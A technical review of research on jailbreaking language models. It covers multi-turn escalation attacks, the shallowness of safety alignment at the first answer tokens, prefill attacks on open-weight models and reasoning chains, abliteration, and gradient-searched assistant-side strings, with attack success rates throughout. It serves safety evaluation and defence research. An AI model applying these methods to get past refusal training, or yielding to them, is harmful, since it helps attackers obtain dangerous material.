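The two attacks that write their messages during the conversation also did best under both controls. This suggests that using the target's replies helps, but the five attacks differ in too many other ways to be sure. Li and colleagues ran a more closely matched test in the *SoK* survey, comparing three versions of X-Teaming with seven turns each and the same number of retries. On GPT-4o, the version with a single fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests. Success rose to 64% when an algorithm chose among several plans based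 on their scores, and to 82% when a language model read the whole conversation and made the choice. Both stronger versions had several plans to choose from, so the 18-point difference between them probably comes from how they chose.

Extra attempts clearly help, but an attacker doesn't need a new plan for each one. Zhang and colleagues compared the message writers from Crescendo and X-Teaming, giving both the same rules for revising messages and restarting. Crescendo's writer used the same strategy in every run and relied on random variation to make each conversation different, while X-Teaming's used a new plan for each run. Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming's gradually caught up.

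Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's other parts. The combined attack beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 target models under a fixed budget, which supports their account of which parts matter. They scored this test with a single judge.

### Escalating or just asking again

Tests with a fixed message budget measure how well an attack performs, but not whether repeating the request would have worked as well. Li and colleagues tested this using Foot-in-the-Door and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. In one condition, they simply made the request. In another, an attacker model rephrased it after each refusal, up to ten times, without adding harmless context. Foot-in-the-Door also had ten turns, but it started with safe, related topics and gradually moved to more sensitive ones.

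| Target model | Direct request | Persistent rephrasing | Foot-in-the-Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence raised the success rate by two to six percentage points. On GPT-4o, if ten attempts each had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded for 72% of requests, about the same as Foot-in-the-Door. Persistence actually succeeded for 18%, so the attempts were far from independent, and most requests that failed once kept failing. Extra attempts at the same question therefore can't explain why escalation succeeded in this test.

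But persistence is a poor control for conversation length, because the conversation fills up with refusals, which seem to make further refusals more likely. A successful escalation fills up with helpful answers instead. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the build-up and how much from avoiding refusals. Ten fresh conversations would have been a fairer test of extra attempts, and ten turns of unrelated small talk would have been a fairer test of length.

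The scoring is another concern, because GPT-4o was the only judge and an attack counted as a success if any reply scored at least four out of five. This could favour escalation, which produces many partly harmful replies, over direct requests, which mostly produce plain refusals. Foot-in-the-Door was also the attack whose success rate fell most under three judges in MT-JailBench. Its rate there, 17.6%, is about the same as the rate for persistence in this study, although the two studies used different requests and judges. Crescendo's results under both controls are stronger evidence that escalation works.

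Li and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of question order from the effect of the number of questions. They used a different attack, which asks a series of preparatory questions before the harmful one, and tested it on seven open-weight models with 50 final requests. Across three conditions with the same number of turns, the preparatory questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild, or came in random order.

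On Llama 3, the rising order succeeded on 82% of the requests, compared with 46% for mild questions and 48% for random order. Mild questions did exactly as well as the rising order on both versions of Vicuna, an early open chat model, as did random order on Mistral. The survey's description of the rising order as the strongest on every model doesn't account for these ties. On Qwen2, all three conditions succeeded on at least 94% of requests, leaving little room for a difference.

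Only the random order tests the effect of sequence alone, because the mild questions also contain less harmful material. It did much worse than the rising order on Vicuna and Llama 3 and somewhat worse on ChatGLM, but the gap on Gemma 2 was only three requests out of 50. Order can therefore matter a great deal when the length is the same, though how much depends on the model. Li and colleagues are suitably cautious in their formal finding, where they describe the results as "consistent with a contribution" from organisation beyond the amount of context.

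### Conversations rewritten as single prompts

In *One-Shot is Enough*, an early version of *M2S*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether multi-turn attacks depend on the sequence of exchanges by putting each attack into one message. They took the 537 successful human jailbreaks in the MHJ dataset, dropped the model's replies, and arranged the attacker's messages in a single prompt using three fixed layouts. For comparison, they ran the original messages as a conversation with the same target. They counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 0.25 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, a threshold chosen to match human labels.

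| Target model | Original conversation | Range of the three layouts | Best layout for each attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.5 points on GPT-4o comes from the last column, which takes the most harmful of three answers for each attack. The original conversation had only one attempt, so the comparison is again unequal. Individual layouts beat the conversation in six of the 12 comparisons and lost in the other six. They produced fewer answers with a perfect harmfulness score in ten of the 12. On GPT-4o mini, the share of such answers was 31.7% for the conversation and between 15.6% and 22.9% for the individual layouts.

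A single prompt often seems to work about as well as a replayed conversation, though it tends to produce less harmful answers. The difference also depended on the tactic. Some prompts with distracting instructions worked better as a single message, while attempts to make the model continue after a refusal seemed to need a real multi-turn conversation.

These results don't show that an attacker can skip the conversation. Human testers found the messages by talking to a model for many minutes and adjusting to its replies, and the conversion used only their successful attacks. The comparison also leaves out the main advantage of a live conversation, because the replayed messages stayed the same even when a new target answered differently.

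The conversion also keeps some of the gradual build-up. The prompts ask the model to answer each message in order, so it has usually answered the earlier ones before it reaches the last. Those answers are part of the text it continues from, much as its earlier replies would be in a conversation. Ha and colleagues therefore show that attacks can often succeed without boundaries between turns, but they don't show that attacks can succeed without the intermediate answers.

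In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the single-prompt versions of Crescendo that worked included the model's replies. The researchers pointed out that this isn't a practical attack, since the attacker must supply replies that only a successful conversation would have produced.

Song and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that the multi-turn attacks in their benchmark succeeded more often than single-turn attacks generated for the same harmful aims by another program, ADV-LLM. The gap grew with the number of turns and reached 44.8 points in one category of six-turn attacks. But the benchmark keeps only multi-turn attacks that had already worked on test models, and the single-turn attacks came from a different generator. The comparison therefore shows that the benchmark's attacks are strong, but it doesn't show that the extra turns are the reason. Ha and colleagues'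 experiment is a better test of format because it used the same messages in both forms.

### How much of the conversation an attack still needs

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, left the attacker's messages unchanged and removed the earliest ones. They took a successful attack, sent only its last k messages in a new conversation, and let the target write fresh replies. They call the smallest k that recovers the original result the effective horizon:

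H = min { k : score of the last k messages ≥ original score − ε },

where ε is the largest drop in the judge's score that they allow. If a five-turn attack still works with its last two messages, its horizon is 2 and its horizon ratio is 2/5, or 0.4.

They measured this for X-Teaming against Llama 3.3 70B and for TROJail, a trained attacker, against Llama 3.1 8B, with at most five turns per attack. For successful attacks with three or more turns, the average ratio was around 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger test with 1,500 harmful requests, X-Teaming produced 111 successful five-turn attacks, with an average ratio of 0.51.

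Two-turn attacks are the easiest to interpret, because their ratio can only be 0.5 or 1. The ratio averaged 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, so the final message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively. Similarly, when He and colleagues had earlier removed one exchange at a time from successful attacks, about half the exchanges proved redundant.

The method probably makes horizons look shorter than they are, because one lucky replay is enough to produce a short horizon. Suppose the last message works by itself 30% of the time and the full conversation works 90% of the time. The measured horizon would be 1 in 30% of cases, even though the earlier messages triple the chance of success. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates. They also leave the horizon undefined if no replay recovers the original score, so the averages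 cover only attacks they could reproduce.

A short horizon also doesn't mean the earlier turns were unnecessary, because the attacker may have needed the target's first replies to work out what to ask next. Wei and colleagues distinguish recovering an attack from discovering it. The same distinction limits what single-prompt conversions can show, since a prompt that works on its own may have taken a whole conversation to find.

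In this experiment, removing half the messages often didn't ruin the attack, which weakens the explanation that multi-turn attacks work by wearing the model down over a long exchange. But an average ratio near a half means that many of the longer attacks still needed at least two messages, so the conversation wasn't just a way to find one good prompt.

### What happens inside the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues also examined model activations to explain why Crescendo succeeds, and suggested that the attack works by keeping the model from detecting the harm.

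In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used a broader set of tests and reached a different conclusion. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming on three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. To measure harmfulness, they paired each harmful goal with a harmless one on the same topic and averaged the model's activations for each group. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction in activation space, and scored each new conversation by how far it lay along that direction.

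Attacks became easier to distinguish from harmless conversations as they went on, especially with Crescendo and ActorAttack. The score generally worked best when the model had the whole conversation, and less well when it had only the latest message or when the researchers compressed the conversation into a single user message. Some of the information that separates attacks from harmless conversations must therefore come from earlier turns and from how the conversation is divided into turns.

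Husieva and Alvarez also computed a direction separating successful attacks from failed ones, as a rough proxy for refusal, and found that it was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. They conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by hiding the harm from the model. They suggest that the model may represent a conversation as harmful and still comply, because its representation of harm is partly separate from whatever produces a refusal.

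The two studies measured different things, so they are less contradictory than they seem. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the tokens of the final answer and trained their classifier on single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez looked at activations around the end of the attacker's message, and their most successful direction came from the final turns of multi-turn attacks. A conversation could look harmless by the standards of single requests and still differ clearly from an ordinary conversation, which would explain why a detector trained only on single requests misses such attacks.

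Husieva and Alvarez themselves raise a simpler possible explanation for the newer result. Later messages in an attack may just state the harmful aim more openly, which makes it easier to detect. A direction computed from final turns should also work best on late turns. And although a researcher can extract a signal from the activations using labelled examples, that signal may not affect what the model writes.

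The directions also differed between attacks. Those from Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most similar, while X-Teaming's had little in common with either. A direction from one attack usually worked less well on another, so the score may partly reflect the style of a particular attack rather than harm in general.

All of these findings are correlations. Neither study changed the harmfulness signal to test whether the model would then refuse, and Husieva and Alvarez name that experiment as the next step.

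## Why refusal depends on the first few tokens of the answer

A prefill attack leaves the request unchanged and replaces the opening of the answer, so its success depends on how safety training affected the rest of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argued that this training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, enough to start a refusal, and leaves later predictions close to those of the base model, the version before chat and refusal training. They called this shallow safety alignment.

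The models' refusals nearly always opened with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Both models are old, but other researchers have since repeated some of the main measurements on newer ones.

### One small factor in a long product

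The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the request x and the tokens before it:

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

The probability that a model gives a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, so one very small probability makes the whole product very small. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the rest of the answer certain once that token is present. The model would never give the answer by itself, but would always complete it if someone supplied the first token.

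As a less extreme example with invented numbers, suppose a harmful answer has an opening and four further passages, and the model can switch to a refusal at each passage.

| | Shallow model | Deeper model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses at the opening | 99% | 90% |
| Turns back at each later passage | 2% | 45% |
| Completes the harmful answer when asked directly | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| Completes it when the attacker supplies the opening | 92% | 9.2% |

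For the shallow model, the third row is 0.01 × 0.98⁴, and for the deeper one it is 0.10 × 0.55⁴. These products are nearly equal, so a safety test that uses only direct requests would give the two models the same rating. The attacker's opening removes the first factor from each product, which makes the shallow model a hundred times more likely to complete the answer and the deeper one ten times more likely. A longer prefill that also supplies two of the four later passages removes two more factors, and the probabilities rise to 96% and 30%.

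Qi and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why attackers can succeed by varying the sampling settings and drawing many answers. Some of the answers will not start with the usual refusal, and after that little prevents a harmful answer. This attack produced harmful output for 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests on Llama 2 7B Chat.

### Comparing the two models token by token

To see where training had changed the model, Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model with its base model at every position of a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At position k it is

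D(k) = Σᵥ A(v) × ln( A(v) / B(v) ),

where A(v) and B(v) are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to token v after the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the two models make identical predictions, D(k) is zero.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model can only refuse or comply. If the base model refuses 20% of the time at the opening and the aligned model 99%, the divergence is 1.54. If the chance of switching to a refusal after starting to comply is 1% in the base model and 2% in the aligned one, the divergence at that later point is only 0.004.

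The harmful answers came from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so neither of the models being compared had written them. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline on Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 at late positions.

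These curves are direct measurements, but using them to locate the effects of safety training requires an inference. As Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence does not show whether a change made the model safer. It also reflects everything else that developers taught the model after pretraining, such as style and formatting. When Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one, most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The number of such tokens fell from about 45 to 35 over the course of harmful answers, but it also fell from 30 to 25 over harmless ones. So some of the early concentration probably comes from chat training in general.

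### Changing the opening by force

Qi and colleagues tested the idea more directly in two experiments that controlled how the answer began. In one, they gave base models the HEx-PHI requests and forced each answer to start with a few words of refusal. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B base, harmful | Gemma 7B base, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
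| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests with no forced opening. A base model with no safety training can therefore look almost as safe as an aligned one when its answer is made to start with half a dozen words of a refusal, because it learned from the many refusals in its pretraining data how they continue. Training could thus make a model appear safe by teaching it only the opening, though this result doesn't show that it did.

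In the other experiment, the researchers gave aligned models the first k tokens of a harmful answer and let them continue. Llama 2 7B Chat, which had answered almost none of the requests harmfully when asked directly, did so for 42.1% of them after five supplied tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as the theory predicts. But the model still avoided a harmful answer in 43% of cases after 40 tokens, so it was well short of the extreme case in which a model offers no resistance after the opening.

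A longer prefill does not always work better. In *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the success rate on Llama 3 8B Instruct was 81.5% with ten supplied tokens, 78.8% with 20 and 68.5% with 40. Perhaps the extra text made the harm easier to recognise, though the paper doesn't test this.

Qi and colleagues found further support in fine-tuning attacks, which undo a model's safety training by training it further. When they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. To test whether protecting the opening tokens would preserve safety, they repeated the attack with a training rule that strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens and only weakly penalised changes to later ones. After the full attack, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared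 with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma's was 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. This test is better evidence than the measured changes in predictions that much of the refusal behaviour depends on the opening tokens, because it intervenes on those tokens.

### Why training would stop at the opening

Developers train models on whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, yet the effect fades after a few words. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because the training data rarely shows a model how to recover from a harmful opening. People who write example answers have no natural reason to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own answers, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. With the shallow model in the example above, only one practice answer in a hundred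 would reach the point where turning back could be rewarded. This explanation is plausible, but they had to infer it because they had no access to the companies' training runs. To fix the problem, they propose adding training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, makes a stronger, purely mathematical argument. Let hₜ be the harm expected from the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Training that penalises harm then acts on position t with a strength of

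Gₜ = Cov( hₜ , ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

averaged over possible earlier tokens. The second term is the change to the model's parameters that would make token yₜ more likely. The covariance is large if some choices of token lead to much more harm than others. If the first k tokens already settle how harmful the answer will be, then hₜ no longer depends on the later choices, and Gₜ is zero for every position after k. Young calls k the harm horizon. Under these assumptions, shallow alignment is the best solution to the training objective, and neither more data nor longer training would deepen it.

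Real answers probably don't have such a sharp horizon. If 40 tokens of a harmful answer settled the outcome, Llama 2 could not have avoided harm in 43% of cases. Young also proves a weaker result that doesn't require a sharp horizon, in which the training signal shrinks with a token's influence on the eventual harm. The paper contains no experiments, and its harm score is a fixed function, whereas developers use imperfect reward models.

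A model uses the same parameters at every position, so training aimed at the opening of an answer will also shift later predictions. In an appendix, Young predicts that these later shifts do not make the model more likely to recover from a harmful start. If so, a late divergence above zero, such as the 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured, would not be evidence of protection.

An experiment by Bach and colleagues suggests that the shifts can matter. At each step of an answer, they penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, which exaggerated the difference between the two. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this cut the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%. The existing difference must therefore have favoured refusal, but too weakly to produce it reliably. However, a four-token prefill is short and might fall within Young's horizon.

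*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same fact as the refusal-prefix experiment, that base models can already continue a refusal. A model learns little from a token it already predicts with near certainty. After the opening "I cannot" in a training example, the rest of the refusal may be so predictable that it produces almost no learning signal. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the signal at those positions shrinks in proportion to √ε.

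They checked the assumption on the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at what they describe as around 0.5. They call this "soft" support, because many different words can continue the same refusal. This probability is too low for the theorem, because ε is then also 0.5 and the bound no longer forces the signal to be small. The measured rise fits the explanation, but the proof applies to much more predictable text.

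Bach and colleagues instead attribute the problem to incomplete learning caused by the structure of training. They argue that early tokens should receive stronger training signals because they influence all the later ones, while the signal for later tokens weakens over long chains of dependence. Their experiment with the penalty shows that later positions can be strengthened, but it doesn't show that weakening signals caused the shortfall.

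*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training examples greatly affects how shallow a model's alignment is. The paper compares standard direct preference optimisation with a staged curriculum, using 200 unsafe answers to measure how strongly each method suppressed their tokens. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the curriculum. The depth of alignment therefore seems to depend on details of training as well as the objective, so shallow alignment may be avoidable under standard methods.

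### A harmful turn in the middle of a refusal

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the opening of an answer is especially vulnerable. They began the answer with a genuine refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random position, and let the model continue. Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. On a Llama 2 model that the researchers had trained further on ordinary refusals, 25-token passages succeeded 76.6% of the time when inserted partway through and 75.3% when placed at the start.

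This is compatible with shallow alignment, because training has changed the model least in the later part of the answer, where the passage was inserted. But it also shows that a model isn't necessarily safe once it has started refusing, since the most recent text outweighed the earlier refusal. Because safety behaviour may be concentrated near the start of the answer, *ShallowDefend* (2026) tries to make the start more robust by replacing the refusal phrase with an explicit decision that governs the reply. However, overwriting that decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, so the defence would also have to prevent attackers from changing it.

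### Whether the model still registers the harm

A model that continues a harmful answer may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still represent it as harmful but not refuse. Researchers have examined model activations to find out which is happening, as Husieva and Alvarez did for multi-turn attacks.

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked a refusal signal and a harmfulness signal through a prefill, one token at a time. They built each signal from a list of words, such as "sorry" and "cannot" for refusal and "illegal" and "dangerous" for harmfulness, using a method that translates intermediate activations into the model's vocabulary. Both signals weakened during the prefill. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level found in harmless conversations, while the harmfulness signal was still above that level and stayed detectable as the model continued writing.

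Restoring the refusal signal during the attack substantially reduced the attack's success rate on models including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, so the signal affects behaviour and isn't just a by-product of it. However, the signal is defined using words that open refusals. Its decline may partly reflect how unlikely those words are in the middle of an answer.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) trained simple linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless answers using a model's activations at different points in the text. At the last token the model had written, the two kinds of answer were hard to tell apart, and became harder as the answer grew. But when the researchers inserted the markup that normally opens an assistant message, classifiers reading the activations there were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families.

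The inserted markup also usually led well-aligned models to refuse when they continued from it, even deep into a harmful answer. The markup signals the start of a new reply, which is where refusal training has most effect. The model had the information about harm throughout, but used it mainly when it was about to begin an answer.

Fang and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a classifier attached to the final layer of an aligned model. It separated openly harmful requests from ordinary ones well, but often rated prefilled requests as harmless or uncertain. They had trained it on about 11,000 instructions, so it may have performed poorly on text that looked like a partial answer. The token position at which they read the activations may also matter, given what Zhang and colleagues found at the last written token. The classifier's errors therefore don't show that the activations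 lack information about harm.

### Models that reason first

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer, so the reasoning could determine whether they refuse before the answer begins. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether it does. The study gave four open-weight models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain of thought varied much less in how far they complied than answers that shared only the prompt. The reasoning therefore affects the outcome, which isn't always fixed before the reasoning starts.

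To find out when the decision forms, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model continue from there ten times. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different chains of thought had led to opposite outcomes. In a Llama 8B model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this model, the sensitivity to openings had moved from the start of the answer to the start of the reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, the decision formed more gradually. Because the prompts were selected for cases where the reasoning mattered, these patterns may not hold for requests that a model always refuses.

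In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different weak point in some reasoning models. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it along the chain of thought. In models with poor safety scores, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed markup that closes the reasoning before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as the Qwen3 reasoning models, showed little or no drop.

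Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%, which is causal evidence that those heads were suppressing refusal. It is less certain what the score measures, because the classifier's training examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary chat. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect harmful subjects as well as an intention to refuse.

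Neither study shows that reasoning protects a model once an attacker has written the start of its answer. In Zhang and colleagues' prefill tests on AdvBench, supplying the first 25 tokens of the answer cut gpt-oss's refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%.

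## Prefill attacks on open-weight models and commercial APIs

In 2023, Vega and colleagues showed that simple prefills, which supply the opening of a model's reply, could overcome the refusal training of early open-weight models. They called these priming attacks. In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion jailbroke the whole Claude family of the time through its API by combining a prefill with a random search for text to add to the request, as Dotsinski and Eustratiadis recount in *Sockpuppetting* (2026).

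Most early studies tried a few prefills on a few models. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published a far larger test covering 50 open-weight models from six developers.

### 115 prefills for every request

The main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each request, the researchers prepared 115 prefills, five variants of each of 23 kinds. They generated most of these with a publicly available model whose refusals had been removed, so they did not have to get past another model's safety training.

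Two guard models judged the answers. One rated from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help with the harmful goal, and the other gave a yes-or-no verdict. An answer counted as a success only if the first model rated it at least 4 and the second accepted it. Neither model saw the prefill, so the attacker's own words could not count towards a success.

Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if variant v of prefill kind a obtains a successful answer to request r, and 0 otherwise. The study's two success rates are then

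ASR(best) = maxₐ [ share of requests r with S(r, a, v) = 1 for at least one v ]

ASR(any) = share of requests r with S(r, a, v) = 1 for at least one a and v.

The first describes an attacker who picks one kind of prefill and tries its five variants, and the second describes one who tries all 115 prefills. Some requests would succeed in that many attempts even without a prefill, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill and scored the answers the same way, in 23 groups of five. The table gives the results for six leading models of the time.

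| Model | No prefill, 5 tries | No prefill, 115 tries | Best single kind, 5 tries | All kinds, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

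Repeated attempts cannot explain these results. On Kimi-K2-Thinking, 115 requests without a prefill produced a harmful answer less than a tenth as often as five requests with one. DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, because it complied with most requests without a prefill if the attacker repeated them enough times.

The baseline matters even more for Meta's models. With 115 tries per request, prefills succeeded on 98.3% of the test set against Llama 3.1 8B, but repeating the plain request succeeded on 93.3%. With five tries, the figures were 93.3% and 67.0% for the 8B model, and 91.1% and 23.5% for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest version. For models with weak refusal training, the five-try figures therefore show the effect of prefilling more clearly, because 115 plain requests already succeed on most of the test set.

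Larger models were generally no safer. With all the prefills available, success rates on the chat versions of Llama 3 stayed between 96.6% and 98.3% across sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The one clear trend was in a Qwen3 family of reasoning models, where the rate rose from 69.8% on the smallest model to 84.4% on the largest. Struppek and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends more on training than on size.

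Qwen3-Next Thinking's apparent robustness, much greater than that of the other models, depends heavily on the rule that both judges must agree. With all kinds of prefill available, the attack success rate would have been 95.5% using one judge alone and 100% using the other. The joint rate is only 75.4% because the two judges often accepted different answers to the same request. As in MT-JailBench, requiring agreement can discard real successes, so the true rate for this model could be well above the figure in the table.

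### Reasoning models

An attacker can insert text at the start of a reasoning model's reasoning or at the start of its answer. Struppek and colleagues mainly inserted it in the reasoning. When an attack succeeded on the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, the harmful material typically appeared in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the harmful text was usually well organised, with numbered steps or working code.

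That choice is reasonable for open-weight models, since anyone who runs the model can read its reasoning. But it means the figures don't apply when a company hides the reasoning from its users, because the attacker might then see only a refusal in the same exchange.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted this kind of attack better than the other models tested. With all 115 prefills placed in its reasoning, both judges found a harmful answer for only 25.1% of the requests. The judges again differed widely, as one found harmful answers for 40.2% of requests and the other for 84.4%. The model usually noted that the request was not allowed and then refused. This resistance fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the smaller gpt-oss model decides gradually whether to refuse.

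This model's safety seems to depend heavily on its reasoning. Skipping the reasoning, without any prefill, raised the share of requests the model complied with at least once in 115 tries from 0.6% to 29.6%. Adding prefills to the answer then raised the rate to 100%, the figure in the table. Prefills tailored to individual models also largely overcame their resistance, with success rates of 92.2% on gpt-oss-120b and up to 83.8% on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

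### How good the answers are

Struppek and colleagues measured how much prefilling damaged the models' answers to harmless questions. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have taken sensitive expertise. On gpt-oss-120b with its reasoning skipped, nearly every kind of prefill lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 10 to 54 percentage points from a baseline of 96.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average loss was 14.8 points. The Qwen3-Next models, which kept reasoning, lost little or no accuracy on MATH-500 with most kinds of prefill.

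Struppek and colleagues argue that many harmful requests call for factual knowledge more than reasoning, and that models which are accurate on ordinary questions will mostly be accurate on harmful ones. The argument is weakest for gpt-oss-120b, because the attack that worked every time was also the one that damaged the model's reasoning. The researchers tested fairly general requests, not specialised technical ones, and they acknowledge that success rates and answer quality might both differ for specialised requests.

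An attacker who has the weights can also remove the refusals permanently by editing the model, a technique called abliteration. With five tries per request and no prefill, the success rates on abliterated models were 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The full set of prefills achieved similar rates on the unedited models.

The quality of the answers differed more than the success rates did. For each request, GPT-5.2 compared the most helpful answer from each method. It preferred the prefilled answer 86.9% of the time on gpt-oss-120b, but it preferred the abliterated model's answer 85.8% of the time on Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% on Qwen3-Next Thinking. The comparison favoured prefilling, because its best answer could come from as many as 115 attempts, while the abliterated models had five. Prefilling still lost on the Qwen models, so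 it was clearly the worse way to get a detailed answer from them. Its advantage is that it takes a few lines of code and does not change the model.

### Automated search for prefills

Struppek and colleagues chose their 23 kinds of prefill in advance. An attacker can also search for wording that suits a particular model. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis compared a search that takes very little computation with one that takes a great deal, on three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters.

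The low-compute version tried three simple variants of a standard prefill on each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. On 100 AdvBench requests, it succeeded on 99% with Qwen3 8B, 90% with Llama 3.1 8B and 22% with Gemma 7B. The standard prefill alone succeeded on only 61% with Qwen3 8B. A defence tested against one well-known prefill may therefore look much stronger than it is, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis advise researchers to test against a range of prefills.

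The expensive version builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack that uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens, often meaningless to a person, that makes a jailbreak more likely. Let x be the harmful request, t a target sentence in which the model agrees to help, and s the string. GCG adds s to the end of the user's message and searches for

s* = argmaxₛ P(t | user: x + s).

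Dotsinski and Eustratiadis move the string into the assistant's reply, so that the search becomes

s* = argmaxₛ P(t | user: x, assistant: s).

They call this sockpuppetting, after the fake online accounts that people use to agree with themselves. They optimised one string on 25 requests at once, so that it would work on unseen requests, and tested it on 100 others. The strongest version, which lengthens the string in stages, succeeded on 71 of the 100 requests with Llama 3.1 8B. This was up to 64 percentage points better than GCG under the same conditions.

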